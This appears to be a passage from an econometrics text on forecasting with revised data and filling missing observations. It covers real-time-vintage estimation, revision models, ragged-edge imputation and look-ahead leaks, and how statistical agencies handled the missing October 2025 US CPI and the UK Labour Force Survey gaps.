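| Quarter to predict | Target, real-time-vintage | Predictor, real-time-vintage | Target, February vintage | Predictor, February vintage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 (May) | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Quarter 3 | 3.0 | 1.0 (August) | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| Quarter 4 | 2.2 | 3.0 (November) | 2.2 | 2.6 |

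The February forecast of the next quarter starts from 2.2, a first release. With real-time-vintage estimation, every predictor in the sample is a first release too. A second lag would be a figure the agency has had one quarter to revise, in both the sample and the forecast. For example, the second lag for quarter 3 would be the August value for quarter 1, which is 2.4 rather than the original 2.0.

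The data are relatively easy to collect because the researcher only adds one row when the sample grows by a quarter and leaves the old rows unchanged. Conventional estimation needs a complete new history for every forecast origin.

Koenig and colleagues justify using first releases as the target, even when the aim is to predict the revised figure, by assuming that revisions are news. Including revisions in the target then adds only random variation, which makes the coefficients less precise without changing them on average. If revisions are noise, the same reasoning favors the revised figure as the target, because the first release is then more erratic.

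With a single predictor and T past observations, they calculate the expected gain from removing the revisions. Let s be the share of the unexplained variation in the revised target that comes from revisions. The forecast error variance with first releases as the target, divided by the variance with revised values, averages

$$1-\frac{2s}{T+1}$$

They put s at 0.68 for US GDP, which gives a ratio of 0.935 with 20 observations and 0.993 with 200, so the choice of target hardly matters in a long sample.

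### Predicting GDP from three monthly indicators

Koenig and colleagues tested the method by forecasting US GDP growth in the current quarter. Their predictors were the last five monthly changes in employment, industrial production and real retail sales. The data start in 1980 and the 32 forecasts run from 1990 to 1997. The table gives RMSFEs in percentage points at an annual rate, measured against GDP growth as published in January 1999.

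| Target in the estimation sample | Predictors in the estimation sample | RMSFE |
|---|---|---|
| First releases | As they stood at each past origin | 1.40 |
| First releases | First releases only | 1.59 |
| Latest vintage at the forecast origin | As they stood at each past origin | 1.62 |
| Latest vintage at the forecast origin | Latest vintage at the forecast origin | 1.71 |
| January 1999 data | January 1999 data | 1.86 |

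Real-time-vintage estimation cut the error by 18 percent compared with conventional estimation. When Koenig and colleagues scored the forecasts against the advance estimate instead, the reduction was 27 percent, from 1.07 to 0.78. The model beat the Blue Chip consensus, an average of professional forecasts, when it was estimated on real-time-vintage data but not when it was estimated conventionally. The consensus had an error of 1.48 against the January 1999 values.

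The last row shows the results of an ordinary pseudo out-of-sample test. As in the exchange rate studies, this test made the model look worse than it was, because revised GDP was harder to predict from revised indicators than from the figures forecasters had seen.

Replacing the predictors lowered the error by 0.09 point, from 1.71 to 1.62, and replacing the target lowered it by another 0.22. Most of the gain therefore came from more precise coefficients rather than from matching the predictors to those used in the forecast. That is plausible for an equation with 16 coefficients and only 40 quarters of data at first. The result is therefore a poor guide to equations with few coefficients and long samples.

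The argument for using first releases depends on revisions being unpredictable, and the evidence for that was borderline. A test of whether the first GDP release and the monthly indicators together predicted the revisions gave a P value of 0.055. The journal version, Koenig, Dolmas and Piger (2003), again found that both ways of using real-time predictors beat conventional estimation.

### Modeling the revisions

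Real-time-vintage estimation adapts the coefficients to early data. The alternative is to estimate what the early data will become after revision, and then apply coefficients that suit revised data. Kishor and Koenig do this in three steps:

1. Decide how many revisions it takes before further ones are unpredictable, and estimate a VAR only on figures that have had that many. This leaves out the most recent observations.
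2. Estimate a second set of equations that relate earlier releases to those mature values. The equations allow for noise, news and errors that persist from one release to the next.
3. Use the Kalman filter, a procedure that updates an estimate as each new observation arrives, to predict the mature values of recent periods. Start the VAR forecast from these predictions.

In the autoregression above, suppose the previous quarter's revised value was 1.0 and the new first release is 2.0. The model's prediction for the current quarter was 0.8, so the release is 1.2 above it. The filter adds 59 percent of that gap to the prediction, which gives an estimated current value of 0.8 + 0.59 × 1.2 = 1.51. The forecast for the next quarter is then 0.8 × 1.51 = 1.21, compared with 1.60 from conventional practice. In a long sample, a real-time-vintage regression with two lags would give the same weights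 without a model of revisions.

Kishor and Koenig tested their method on annual US data, scoring ten forecasts for 1992–2001 against the values available in 2003. The table compares its RMSFEs, in percentage points, with those from conventional real-time estimation, a filter that treats all revisions as pure noise, and a pseudo out-of-sample test.

| Target and second variable | Pseudo out-of-sample | Conventional real-time | Noise-only filter | Kishor and Koenig |
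|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, with the output–consumption ratio | 1.41 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 1.49 |
| GDP growth, with unemployment | 1.44 | 1.97 | 1.86 | 1.33 |
| Job growth, with unemployment | 0.71 | 0.94 | 1.24 | 0.90 |

The output–consumption model ranked first for GDP growth in both the pseudo test and the conventional real-time test, but the unemployment model ranked first with the new method. A researcher running a real-time test can therefore choose the wrong predictor because of how they estimated the coefficients, even though the test uses only figures that were available at the time. Modeling revisions badly can also be worse than not modeling them, since the noise-only filter did much worse than conventional practice for job growth.

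Ten forecasts are very few. The test also contains some hindsight, because Kishor and Koenig decided that two revisions were enough by running tests on data for 1966–2001, which include all the years they forecast.

Jacobs and van Norden's 2011 model separates news revisions from noise revisions. As Clements and Galvão describe it, every release equals the true value plus a news component, a noise component or both. The true value follows an autoregression whose shocks include the news. An early release lacks the shocks that the agency has not yet learned about, and each later release adds some of them. The noise is a separate error in each release. The researcher estimates all the variances by maximum likelihood with the Kalman filter, and can then calculate how much of each revision is news. The method works best with only a few releases, because the components are hard to tell apart when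 there are many.

A third group of models does not use unobserved true values. A vintage VAR treats the most recent entries in one column of the data triangle as a set of variables and predicts the next column from them. In the invented table, the last two entries, newest quarter first, are 3.0 and 1.2 in November and 2.2 and 2.6 in February. The first equation forecasts growth in the new quarter, published as 2.2. The second forecasts the revised value of November's 3.0, published as 2.6. Repeating the step produces forecasts of later releases, including revised values for quarters that the agency has already published.

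The number of coefficients grows quickly with the number of releases. Following each quarter through three annual updates takes 14 releases, so a model with one lag has 14 equations with 15 coefficients each, or 210 in total. Researchers either reduce this number by assuming that revisions after the first one or two are unpredictable, or shrink the coefficients with Bayesian methods. The extra releases can still be worth including, since Clements and Galvão (2013) found in *Forecasting with vector autoregressive models of data vintages* that models with annual revisions forecast US output growth and inflation better than models with only the first two releases.

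### Gains for output growth and inflation

Real-time-vintage estimation usually improves the forecasts of autoregressions only slightly. Clements and Galvao (2013), in *Real-time forecasting of inflation and output growth with autoregressive models*, report that it lowered the RMSFE by 2 to 4 percent in models that use only a series' own past, and by 8 percent in models with other indicators. Indicators such as industrial production are also revised, so the method has more to correct when a model includes them.

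In *Real-Time Forecasting of Inflation and Output Growth*, Clements and Galvão (2010) simulated data with revisions of a size typical of US figures, and forecast the next first release from samples of 50 quarters. Real-time-vintage estimation helped more when revisions were news, cutting the mean squared error by 2 to 8 percent. When revisions were noise, the result ranged from a 2 percent cut to a slight increase. Noise was the reason to change the coefficient in the worked example, but the noise there was large. A small improvement in the ideal coefficient helps little if that coefficient cannot be estimated precisely from a short sample of noisy first releases.

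In Clements and Galvão's survey, more elaborate methods did not beat real-time-vintage estimation at forecasting first releases of US output growth and inflation. Vintage VARs were more accurate than Kishor and Koenig's method at forecasting revised values. Even on artificial data generated from one of the elaborate models, that model needed a fairly large sample to beat the simple regressions.

Kishor and Koenig's approach did better in later work. Clements and Galvão (2022), in *Density forecasting with Bayesian Vector Autoregressive models under macroeconomic data uncertainty*, forecast output growth, inflation in the GDP deflator, unemployment and a short-term interest rate. They adapted the joint model to quarterly data by treating the eighth release as the truth. They also ran each method with and without stochastic volatility, which lets the typical size of shocks change over time.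 The table gives US RMSFEs, in percentage points of quarterly growth, for 68 one-quarter-ahead forecasts made between 2000 and 2017 and scored against first releases.

| Target | Volatility | Conventional | Real-time-vintage | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output growth | Constant | 0.644 | 0.595 | 0.564 |
| Output growth | Changing | 0.558 | 0.540 | 0.523 |
| Inflation | Constant | 0.277 | 0.264 | 0.253 |
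| Inflation | Changing | 0.250 | 0.252 | 0.256 |

With constant volatility, the joint model cut the error by 12 percent for output growth and 9 percent for inflation. A conventional model with changing volatility cut both errors slightly more. Once changing volatility was included, allowing for revisions still improved the forecasts of output growth but no longer improved those of inflation. A researcher with limited time should therefore add changing volatility to a conventional model before modelling data revisions.

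Scoring against the eighth release shrank the gains for output growth. In the model with changing volatility, the joint method's gain fell from 6 to 3 percent and the real-time-vintage method's gain fell from 3 to 1 percent.

British data gave a different pattern over 50 forecasts. With changing volatility, real-time-vintage estimation reduced the error in forecasting the first release of inflation one quarter ahead by 17 percent, while the joint model reduced it by 6 percent. For output growth a year ahead, the joint model reduced the error by 12 percent and real-time-vintage estimation increased it by 8 percent.

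### Ranges and probabilities

Estimating on revised data also distorts the estimated uncertainty of a model's forecasts. In the autoregression, the errors of the conventional regression have an estimated standard deviation of 0.60, which gives a 95 percent range of ±1.18 under a normal distribution. The true standard deviation of the forecast errors is 0.72 for the later value and 0.88 for the first release, which has noise of its own. The range therefore contains the later value about 90 percent of the time and the first release only 82 percent. If revisions are news rather than noise, a conventional range for the first release is too wide.

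Estimating the model on real-time-vintage data gives a forecast range of the right width for the first release, because the regression errors are errors in predicting first releases. If revisions are noise, the same range is too wide for the later value. In the example, a nominal 95 percent range would contain the later value 98 percent of the time.

Clements and Galvão compared whole probability distributions by their log score. For US forecasts one quarter ahead with changing volatility, the joint model's average score on the first release was higher than the conventional model's by 0.096 for output growth and 0.112 for inflation, so it assigned about 10 and 12 percent more probability density to the actual outcomes. When the forecasts were scored against the eighth release, the gain was 13 percent for inflation but only 3 percent for output growth.

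Real-time-vintage estimation improved the forecast distributions of US output growth when the model held volatility constant, but brought no significant gain when the model let volatility change. Clements and Galvão suggest that changing volatility already provides part of the same benefit, because the newest observations in a vintage vary by a different amount from the older, revised ones, and a model whose variance can change adapts to the difference.

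For Britain, the joint model's only significant gain in log score was for output growth a year ahead. The average gain was very large, at 1.57 for the first release, but barely significant, so a few quarters with very poor forecasts probably account for most of it.

### Which method suits which outcome

| Purpose | Method to try first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Point forecast of the first release | Real-time-vintage regression | Its coefficients fit early data and early outcomes |
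| Point forecast of a later value, short archive | Real-time-vintage regression, plus the average past revision | It has few coefficients to estimate |
| Point forecast of a later value, long archive | Vintage VAR or Kishor and Koenig's joint model | Both can use predictable revisions |
| Revised values of quarters already published | Vintage VAR or joint model | A single regression gives no such estimates |
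| Range or distribution, constant volatility | Real-time-vintage regression for the first release | Its errors have the right size |
| Range or distribution, changing volatility | Joint model | It did best in the US comparison |
| Measuring how much of a revision is news | Jacobs and van Norden's model | It separates news from noise |

The choice of estimation data should be the same for the benchmark as for the model under test. Clements and Galvão found that an autoregression became hard to beat once they estimated it on real-time-vintage data. A new indicator can therefore appear useful simply because the researcher estimated the benchmark on the latest vintage.

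Conventional estimation is good enough when the sample is long, the model has few coefficients and the predictors are figures that agencies hardly revise, such as interest rates or business surveys. It also loses little when the series has low persistence. A gain of 2 percent in RMSFE would rarely change a forecaster's decisions, and few archives are long enough to confirm a gain that small. In one of Clements and Galvão's simulations, real-time-vintage estimation cut the forecast error for output growth by 10 percent, but the improvement was significant in only 47 percent of the trials when tested on 50 quarters.

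All these methods assume that agencies will revise their figures in much the same way as before. Real-time-vintage estimation requires a stable relationship between early data and the outcome. The joint model and the vintage VAR also require the size and persistence of each revision to stay the same, unless the researcher lets them change. But Clements and Galvão show that revisions to US inflation have generally become smaller since the 1960s, while those to British inflation have grown. This is one reason to let the volatility of the revisions vary too.

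Changes in an agency's methods are harder to handle. Koenig and colleagues recommend testing whether the coefficients shifted at a major change and adding a separate term to the equation if they did. Changes in the release calendar also matter. BEA moved its annual update from July to the fall, so the largest routine corrections now appear in the Philadelphia Fed's November vintage instead of its August one. A vintage VAR with a fixed seasonal pattern, estimated mostly on data released under the old calendar, would predict these corrections a quarter too early.

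## Filling in missing observations

Most forecasting models need a value in every cell they use, but on most forecast dates some of the newest cells are empty, so forecasters usually fill them with estimates. The table shows part of an invented dataset as it might look in mid-May. The survey is an index, and the other columns are monthly changes in percent.

| Month | Share prices | Business survey | Industrial production | Exports |
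|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1.2 | 51.0 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| February | −0.5 | 50.6 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| March | 2.0 | 51.4 | 0.4 | – |
| April | 0.9 | 52.0 | – | – |

A table has a ragged edge when some series end earlier than others. If some production and export figures for March and April are missing, the forecaster could delete those months to get a complete table, but would then lose the newest share prices and survey results. Deleting the production and export columns instead would be just as wasteful.

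### From the last value to the Kalman filter

The simplest way to fill a gap is to repeat the last observed value. April production becomes 0.4, and exports become −0.4 in both March and April. The choice between repeating a level and repeating a growth rate matters, because repeating last month's price level implies zero inflation, while repeating last month's inflation rate implies that prices kept rising at the same pace. A related method fills every gap with the average of the series.

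A separate autoregression for each series combines these two ideas. Suppose production growth averages 0.2 percent and the coefficient on the previous month is 0.3. The estimate for April is then 0.2 + 0.3 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.26 percent. For exports, the forecaster predicts March first and uses that prediction to estimate April. This method ignores the other series, so a collapse in the April survey would not change the estimate for April production.

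Another approach shifts the columns until their last values line up. Production moves down one month and exports two, so the April row becomes 0.9, 52.0, 0.4 and −0.4. Repeating the last value gives the same final row, but shifting the columns also changes the earlier rows. The coefficients therefore describe how April share prices relate to March production, which is the pairing the forecaster has. However, the pairing changes as new figures are released. Once the April production figure comes out, the forecaster has to shift the columns differently and estimate the coefficients again.

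The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm uses the other series to fill the gaps. Stock and Watson used a version of it in their work on diffusion indexes. With principal components, a standard way to calculate factors, it works as follows:

1. Rescale each series to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and put 0 in every gap.
2. Calculate the factors from the filled panel.
3. Replace each gap with the value that the factors imply for that series.
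4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the filled values stop changing.

Suppose the April factor settles at 0.5 and production has a loading of 0.7, meaning that it rises by 0.7 standard deviations when the factor rises by 1. The filled value is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 in rescaled units. If production growth has a mean of 0.2 percent and a standard deviation of 0.5, this converts to 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.35 ≈ 0.38 percent.

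In this example the April factor rests on only two series, and the algorithm takes no account of where the factor stood in March. A factor model with a Kalman filter does. It adds an equation for how the factor moves from month to month:

$$x_{i,t}=\lambda_i f_t+e_{i,t},\qquad f_t=a f_{t-1}+u_t$$

where x is a rescaled series, λ its loading and f the factor. The filter first predicts the April factor from the March one, then corrects the prediction using whichever series have April values. Suppose the prediction is 0.2 with an error variance of 0.6, and the two available series point to 0.5 with an error variance of 0.4. The correction gets a weight of 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4) = 0.6, so the factor is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, and production growth comes out at 0.33 percent instead of 0.38.

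*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Factor Models on Datasets with Arbitrary Pattern of Missing Data* (Bańbura and Modugno, 2014) shows how to estimate a factor model when data are missing in any pattern, including when series start late or appear only once a quarter. The procedure alternates between estimating the factors with the current coefficients and re-estimating the coefficients with the current factors, allowing for uncertainty about the factors.

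### Drawing the missing values

A Bayesian VAR can fill gaps without factors. At each date it implies a joint normal distribution for all its variables, with an expected value for each and a covariance matrix for their surprises. Once some of the variables are known, the distribution of the rest follows from a standard formula. Pfarrhofer used it in the comparison of US and euro-area models. Let the subscript 1 mark the missing variables and 2 the available ones, with expected values μ and covariance blocks Σ. Then

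$$\bar\mu=\mu_1+\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}(y_2-\mu_2),\qquad \bar\Sigma=\Sigma_{11}-\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{22}^{-1}\Sigma_{21}$$

With one missing and one available variable, this needs only a few numbers. Suppose a model expects output growth of 0.2 percent with a standard deviation of 0.6, and employment growth of 0.1 percent with a standard deviation of 0.2. The surprises in the two have a correlation of 0.5. Employment growth then comes in at 0.3 percent, 0.2 above its expected value. The estimate for output growth becomes

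$$0.2+0.5\times\frac{0.6}{0.2}\times(0.3-0.1)=0.5$$

and its standard deviation falls to

$$0.6\times\sqrt{1-0.5^2}\approx0.52$$

The good employment figure more than doubled the estimate of output growth but reduced its standard deviation by only 13 percent. The remaining uncertainty depends on the correlation, not on the employment figure, so it would be the same if employment had come in at −0.3.

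A forecaster who types 0.5 into the dataset and carries on as if an agency had published it loses the 0.52. Suppose next month's output growth depends on this month's with a coefficient of 0.5, plus a new shock with a standard deviation of 0.6. The correct standard deviation of next month's forecast error is

$$\sqrt{0.5^2\times0.52^2+0.6^2}\approx0.65$$

but the forecaster will use 0.60. A 95 percent interval then has a true coverage of about 93 percent, which is a small error. For total growth over the two months it is serious, because the missing month is itself part of the target. The correct standard deviation is √(1.5² × 0.52² + 0.6²) ≈ 0.98, so an interval based on 0.60 contains the outcome only about 77 percent of the time.

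Pfarrhofer avoids this by drawing the missing values at random from their distribution and re-estimating the coefficients on each completed dataset, thousands of times. The spread of the resulting forecasts includes the uncertainty about the missing values. If a month has no data at all, the draws come from the model's ordinary forecast for that month.

Some newer models do not impute missing values. In *MACROCAST*, Carriero, Pettenuzzo and Shekhar (2026) mark missing values with a special code, and training determines how their pretrained forecasting model uses it.

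### How much the method matters for accuracy

The best way to fill in a missing observation depends on how persistent the series is. The next table gives the standard deviation of the error in one filled month when the series follows an autoregression with known coefficients and shocks of 0.6. The last row adds the employment figure from the example above.

| Fill | Coefficient of 0.3 | Coefficient of 0.9 |
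|---|---|---|
| Last value | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Average of the series | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| Autoregression | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Autoregression plus employment | 0.52 | 0.52 |

Filling in a missing observation by repeating the last value works almost as well as using an autoregression for a persistent series such as the unemployment rate. It works poorly for an erratic growth rate, for which the series average is almost as good as an autoregression. The average is a poor choice for a persistent series.

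Large differences in the filled-in values can produce small differences in the forecasts. When the coefficient is 0.3, 30 percent of the error in the filled month passes into the forecast for the following month, and adding employment lowers the RMSFE of that forecast by 1 percent, compared with 6 percent when the coefficient is 0.9.

Published comparisons are broadly consistent with this. In *Factor MIDAS for Nowcasting and Forecasting with Ragged-Edge Data*, Marcellino and Schumacher (2010) forecast German GDP using factors estimated by shifting columns, with the EM algorithm and with a Kalman filter. They found no substantial difference between the three methods.

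Computing time can decide which method is used to fill in missing observations. *Benchmarking Econometric and Machine Learning Methodologies in Nowcasting* (2022) tried series averages, autoregressive moving-average forecasts and the EM algorithm. The EM algorithm took about 3.5 minutes for a single vintage in one of the test periods, and every vintage needs its own run because its gaps are different. At that speed, 200 vintages would take almost 12 hours. The study chose series averages, which take almost no time, and used them for every model to keep the comparison even, though this could hide the strength of a model that handles gaps well by itself.

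### How imputation lets the future in

If a researcher fills in missing observations using the full dataset and then truncates it at successive forecast origins, the filled values in the earlier samples still depend on data from after those origins.

Interpolation can make a series look more predictable than it is, because the filled value depends on later data. Suppose monthly changes in a series are purely random, with a variance of 1, and a researcher fills a gap with the average of the months on either side. The filled value is (a + y)/2, where a is the month before and y the month after. If the researcher then uses the filled value to forecast y, the covariance between the two is 0.5 and the variance of the filled value is also 0.5, so the best coefficient is 1. The error variance is 0.5, so the forecast appears to explain half the variance of a series that can't be predicted. One gap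 in a long sample will barely change the coefficients, but a researcher who interpolates a quarterly series to get monthly values creates the problem in most months.

| Leak | How it happens | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothing or interpolating over the full sample | Values from both sides of a gap, or factors from the whole period, determine the fill | Cut the raw data at the forecast origin, impute again and compare the filled values |
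| Backward filling | The next published value goes into the gap, often at the start of a series that begins late | Look for filled values that exactly equal the next observation |
| Scaling with full-sample means | The mean and standard deviation include years after the forecast origin | Calculate both from the scaled data up to the origin; they should be 0 and 1 |

Scaling is the easiest of these to overlook. If growth averaged 1.0 percent in the first half of a sample and 0.4 percent in the second, the full-sample mean is 0.7 percent. Filling a gap in the first half with 0.7 percent therefore uses information about a slowdown that had not yet happened. Pfarrhofer standardizes each vintage separately, which prevents this in a real-time test.

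Adding a large number, such as 100, to every observation after the forecast origin and rerunning the whole program will detect all three leaks. If a filled value or a forecast for that origin changes, the program has used later data. Smoothing within a vintage is harmless, because a forecaster in May could use April data to improve an estimate for March.

Blanchet, Hernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Series Imputation with Wasserstein Interpolation for Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff*, point out that fills based only on earlier data avoid look-ahead bias but vary more than fills based on the whole dataset. They combine several estimates that use different amounts of later information, so that the researcher can trade bias against variance. In *Bayesian Imputation with Optimal Look-Ahead-Bias and Variance Tradeoff* (2022), the best setting for data missing at random allowed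 only a little look-ahead bias, because the bias grew quickly. A researcher training a model for future use might accept that much bias to reduce the variance. Even a little is hard to defend when measuring how well a method would have done in the past, since forecasters at the time had only the less precise fills.

### The missing October of 2025

The gaps discussed so far are temporary and would fill within a few weeks, but some values are never published. US government funding lapsed for 43 days from October 1, 2025, the longest such lapse on record. O'Trakoun (2025), in *Phantom Figures*, notes that the US had published the CPI for every month since January 1921 and an unemployment rate for every month since January 1948. Neither figure was published for October 2025.

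*2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* explains how the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) handled the missing October prices. Its staff couldn't collect them during the shutdown and decided not to try afterward, because shops and landlords don't report past prices from memory. BLS normally fills in a missing price using the average price movement of similar items in the same month. It had no such data for October, so its system used its last resort and repeated the last known price. BLS did not publish the resulting October indexes, but it used them to calculate November's.

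BLS knew that its method for filling in missing observations would understate inflation while prices were rising. It kept the method because switching to an untested one at the last minute could have looked like manipulation. A change would also have required public notice, a comment period and new software, which would have delayed later releases.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index* (2025) release of December 18 gave a single two-month change instead of the usual monthly ones, reporting that prices rose 0.2 percent from September to November after seasonal adjustment. The 12-month rate fell from 3.0 to 2.7 percent. Its tables showed a dash for October, except for a few series that BLS compiles from other sources and could still obtain.

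Those exceptions let us check some simple methods of filling in missing observations. The table compares the published October change, in percent, with the estimates from three such methods.

| Series | Published change | Price level repeated | September's change repeated | Half the two-month change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gasoline | −2.1 | 0.0 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
| New vehicles | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
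| Used cars and trucks | 0.7 | 0.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |

Splitting the two-month change worked best for both types of vehicle but missed the fall in gasoline prices, because a 3.0 percent rise in November offset it. Repeating September's change worked worst for gasoline and used cars. Three series in one month are too few to determine which method is best, but they show that interpolation can miss large changes when prices are volatile.

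### How other institutions filled the hole

Users of the CPI each had to find their own solution.

| User | October 2025 value | Uses November prices? |
|---|---|---|
| FRED database | Blank | No |
| US Treasury, for inflation-linked bonds | September index plus the average monthly rise over the previous year | No |
| Cleveland Fed, inflation nowcast | The model's own estimate from December 17 | No |
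| Cleveland Fed, median CPI | Half the change from September to November | Yes |
| BEA, price index for consumer spending | Geometric mean of September and November | Yes |
| BLS, seasonal adjustment of the CPI | Geometric mean of September and November | Yes |
| BLS, productivity figures | Average of September and November | Yes |

The FRED Blog's *A blank space* (2026) explains that the St. Louis Fed never imputes missing observations. A download of US tomato prices still has an empty cell for October 2013, when an earlier shutdown stopped collection. The Treasury, however, needed an index for October 2025 to adjust its inflation-linked bonds in December. Tipswatch (2025), a site for holders of these bonds, reports that the official substitute was 325.604, a rise of 0.25 percent, and that it will never change.

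That figure implies a September index of about 324.8, and the November index later came out at 324.122. The geometric mean of the two is about 324.5, and the Treasury's October value is about 0.35 percent higher. Anyone who treats the Treasury's value as data will find that prices fell almost half a percent in November. Some of the difference is seasonal, because the formula used a yearly average and the index is not seasonally adjusted.

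The Cleveland Fed's *Methodological Approach to Interpolating Missing October 2025 CPI Data* (2025) defends the equal split for its median CPI, which tracks the trend in inflation by taking the middle price change among all components. For each component, the monthly change g is

$$g=\left(\frac{P_{\text{Nov}}}{P_{\text{Sep}}}\right)^{1/2}-1$$

To keep the two months equal, the bank ignored the October prices that BLS did publish. That is reasonable for measuring trend but would be wrong for studying monthly gasoline prices.

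The same bank did the opposite for its forecasting model, using the estimates that the model had produced by the day before the November release (Cleveland Fed, *Inflation Nowcasting Model Methodological Approach to Missing October and November 2025 CPI*, 2025). It then calculated November inflation from the estimated October level and the published November level. If the October estimate was 0.1 point too high, November's will be about 0.1 point too low, and both errors will enter the model.

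The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) needed consumer prices to calculate the PCE price index. Its *Personal Income and Outlays, October and November 2025* (2026) reports that the index rose 0.2 percent in both months. A real-time test can use these figures from January 22, 2026, when BEA published them. In a pseudo out-of-sample test with a forecast origin in early December, they would give the forecast information from after that origin, because the October value depends on November prices that BLS had not yet released. The downloaded series does not mark the October value as an estimate.

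The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) also had to deal with the missing October 2025 data in seasonal adjustment. The CPI's procedure needs an unbroken series, so BLS filled October with the geometric mean of the September and November values. Car insurance had no usable November figure either, so BLS spread the change from September to December evenly over the three months. *Productivity program treatment of missing October 2025 source data* describes a safer treatment for hours worked. The program filled in October to calculate a quarterly average but marked it as missing when estimating the seasonal pattern, so the filled-in value could not affect the pattern.

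### The household survey

The unemployment rate comes from a separate monthly survey of households. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* confirms that the October survey was not conducted and that the bureau will publish no estimates for the month. The bureau also declined to publish fourth-quarter estimates, since a third of the data is missing. Its 2025 averages cover 11 months.

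The gap made November's figures less precise too. Households normally stay in the survey for four consecutive months, so three-quarters of the sample overlaps from one month to the next, but only half of November's sample overlapped with September's. The response rate also fell to 64.0 percent, the lowest on record. BLS estimates that the standard error of the change in the unemployment rate rose by a factor of 1.04 because of fewer responses, 1.06 because of the change in weighting and 1.12 because of the longer interval. The combined factor is 1.23, which raised the smallest statistically significant change from 0.21 to 0.26 percentage point.

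O'Trakoun looked for evidence on October in the share of insured workers claiming unemployment benefits, which had long moved with the unemployment rate. It stayed flat at 1.3 percent. Imputation from related series relies on their past relationship, so a conditional-normal fill based on this share would have shown a stable labor market. But the official unemployment rate had already begun to rise while the insured rate stayed flat. New entrants to the workforce often don't qualify for benefits, and people who have been out of work for a long time may have used theirs up.

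### Later effects on inflation

For most goods and services, repeating September's prices caused no lasting error. When BLS collected prices again in November, the index showed the whole two-month change at once, and its level was right. Rents were different, because BLS surveys each rented home only twice a year. It divides the homes into six panels, and each month it raises the rent index by the sixth root of one panel's change over six months.

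The October 2025 panel had last reported in April 2025. BLS repeated the April rents, so the rent index did not rise in October, and the other five panels could not make up for the missing increase. The index stayed too low until the panel reported again in April 2026. BLS then took the sixth root of a 12-month change, which put about two months of rent growth into one month. Owners' equivalent rent, the CPI's estimate of what homeowners would pay to rent their own homes, had the same problem.

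In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI*, Bowman and Brown (2026) of the Bureau of Labor Statistics recalculated both indexes with four other methods, one of them in two versions. The table shows the results for rent, in percent. The last column is calculated from their index levels.

| Method for October 2025 | Change in October | 12-month rate in March 2026 | Change left for April 2026 |
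|---|---|---|---|
| April rents repeated (published) | 0.00 | 2.56 | 0.49 |
| November's change | 0.24 | 2.81 | 0.26 |
| Average of September's and November's changes | 0.26 | 2.83 | 0.23 |
| The panel's average change since 2021 | 0.44 | 3.01 | 0.05 |
| Random changes for each home, from its history, with an adjustment for aging | 0.53 | 3.11 | −0.04 |

By April 2026 all the versions had almost the same index level, between 445.0 and 445.1, so the last column is a rough test of the fills. The panel's rents rose by about 3 percent over the year. If the method based on past averages was right about October, almost all of that rise came in the first six months. The other panels raised the index by between 0.10 and 0.32 percent a month from November to March, so an April increase of 0.05 percent looks too small. The averages were probably too high because they include the rapid rent increases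 of 2021 and 2022. The two methods that did better both used November data, which a forecaster in October would not have had.

Rent and owners' equivalent rent make up roughly a third of the CPI. Published 12-month rates for owners' equivalent rent were 0.28 to 0.61 percentage points lower than the alternatives, so the overall inflation rate was probably 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points too low from November 2025 to March 2026. At the time, economists cited in a news agency report carried by the radio station WKZO blamed the sharp fall in November's annual rate on the missing data and the late start of that month's price collection, which BLS began on November 14.

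A year later, BLS could not calculate a 12-month change for October 2026 because it had no index for October 2025. The Rational Moderate's *Why October Has No 12-Month Inflation Rate This Year* (2026) gives the last available rate as 3.7 percent, for September, and the expected date of the next as December 10, when the November figures are due. Cameron (2026) reported in *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms* that BLS could publish only a monthly rise on the day of the October release, which was 0.4 percent against a forecast of 0.3.

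An analyst can still calculate a 12-month rate when an observation is missing, but the result depends on how they fill in the missing value. Using the Treasury's October value instead of the geometric mean lowers the rate by more than a third of a percentage point, which is larger than many of the forecast errors evaluators want to measure.

Software can also produce a false rate without warning. *BLS handling of missing data* explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics' database marks the gap with a dash. Many programs drop rows without a number, then calculate annual inflation by comparing each row with the one 12 rows earlier. From November 2025 to October 2026, that row is 13 months earlier. If prices rise by 0.25% a month, each annual rate in that period will be about 0.25 percentage points too high, and October 2026 will have a rate that BLS never published. Matching observations by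 date instead of by position prevents the error.

The shutdown also stopped the survey of household spending for October and November 2025. BLS uses this survey to set the weights in the CPI, so the missing data will affect future weights. BLS has considered reweighting the remaining responses, imputing the spending of individual households, and modeling whole categories of spending.

### Britain's Labour Force Survey

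Response rates to Britain's Labour Force Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, had been falling for years, and the problem became acute in the data for August 2023. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) had collected the data but did not trust them, and it suspended the estimates due in October, as it explained in a notice for *Working and workless households in the UK*.

The Office for National Statistics (ONS) moved a labour market release from October 17 to October 24 and announced (2023) that it would withhold the unadjusted survey figures for June to August. *UK labour market* (2023) instead included a new table of experimental estimates. The ONS took earlier survey levels and, starting with the period from May to July, applied growth rates from payroll tax records and from the number of people claiming unemployment benefits. For example, if the survey had last shown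 30 million people in work and payrolls then grew by 0.2 percent, the estimate would be 30.06 million.

The new table put unemployment at 4.2 percent for June to August. City AM's *Unemployment lower than expected in new 'experimental' figures* compares this with the earlier survey estimate of 4.3 percent for the period ending in July, which the new method also lowered to 4.2 percent. According to SCTP's (2024) summary of a briefing by the Institute for Employment Studies, the survey figures were still missing in January 2024, and the ONS planned to bring them back in February.

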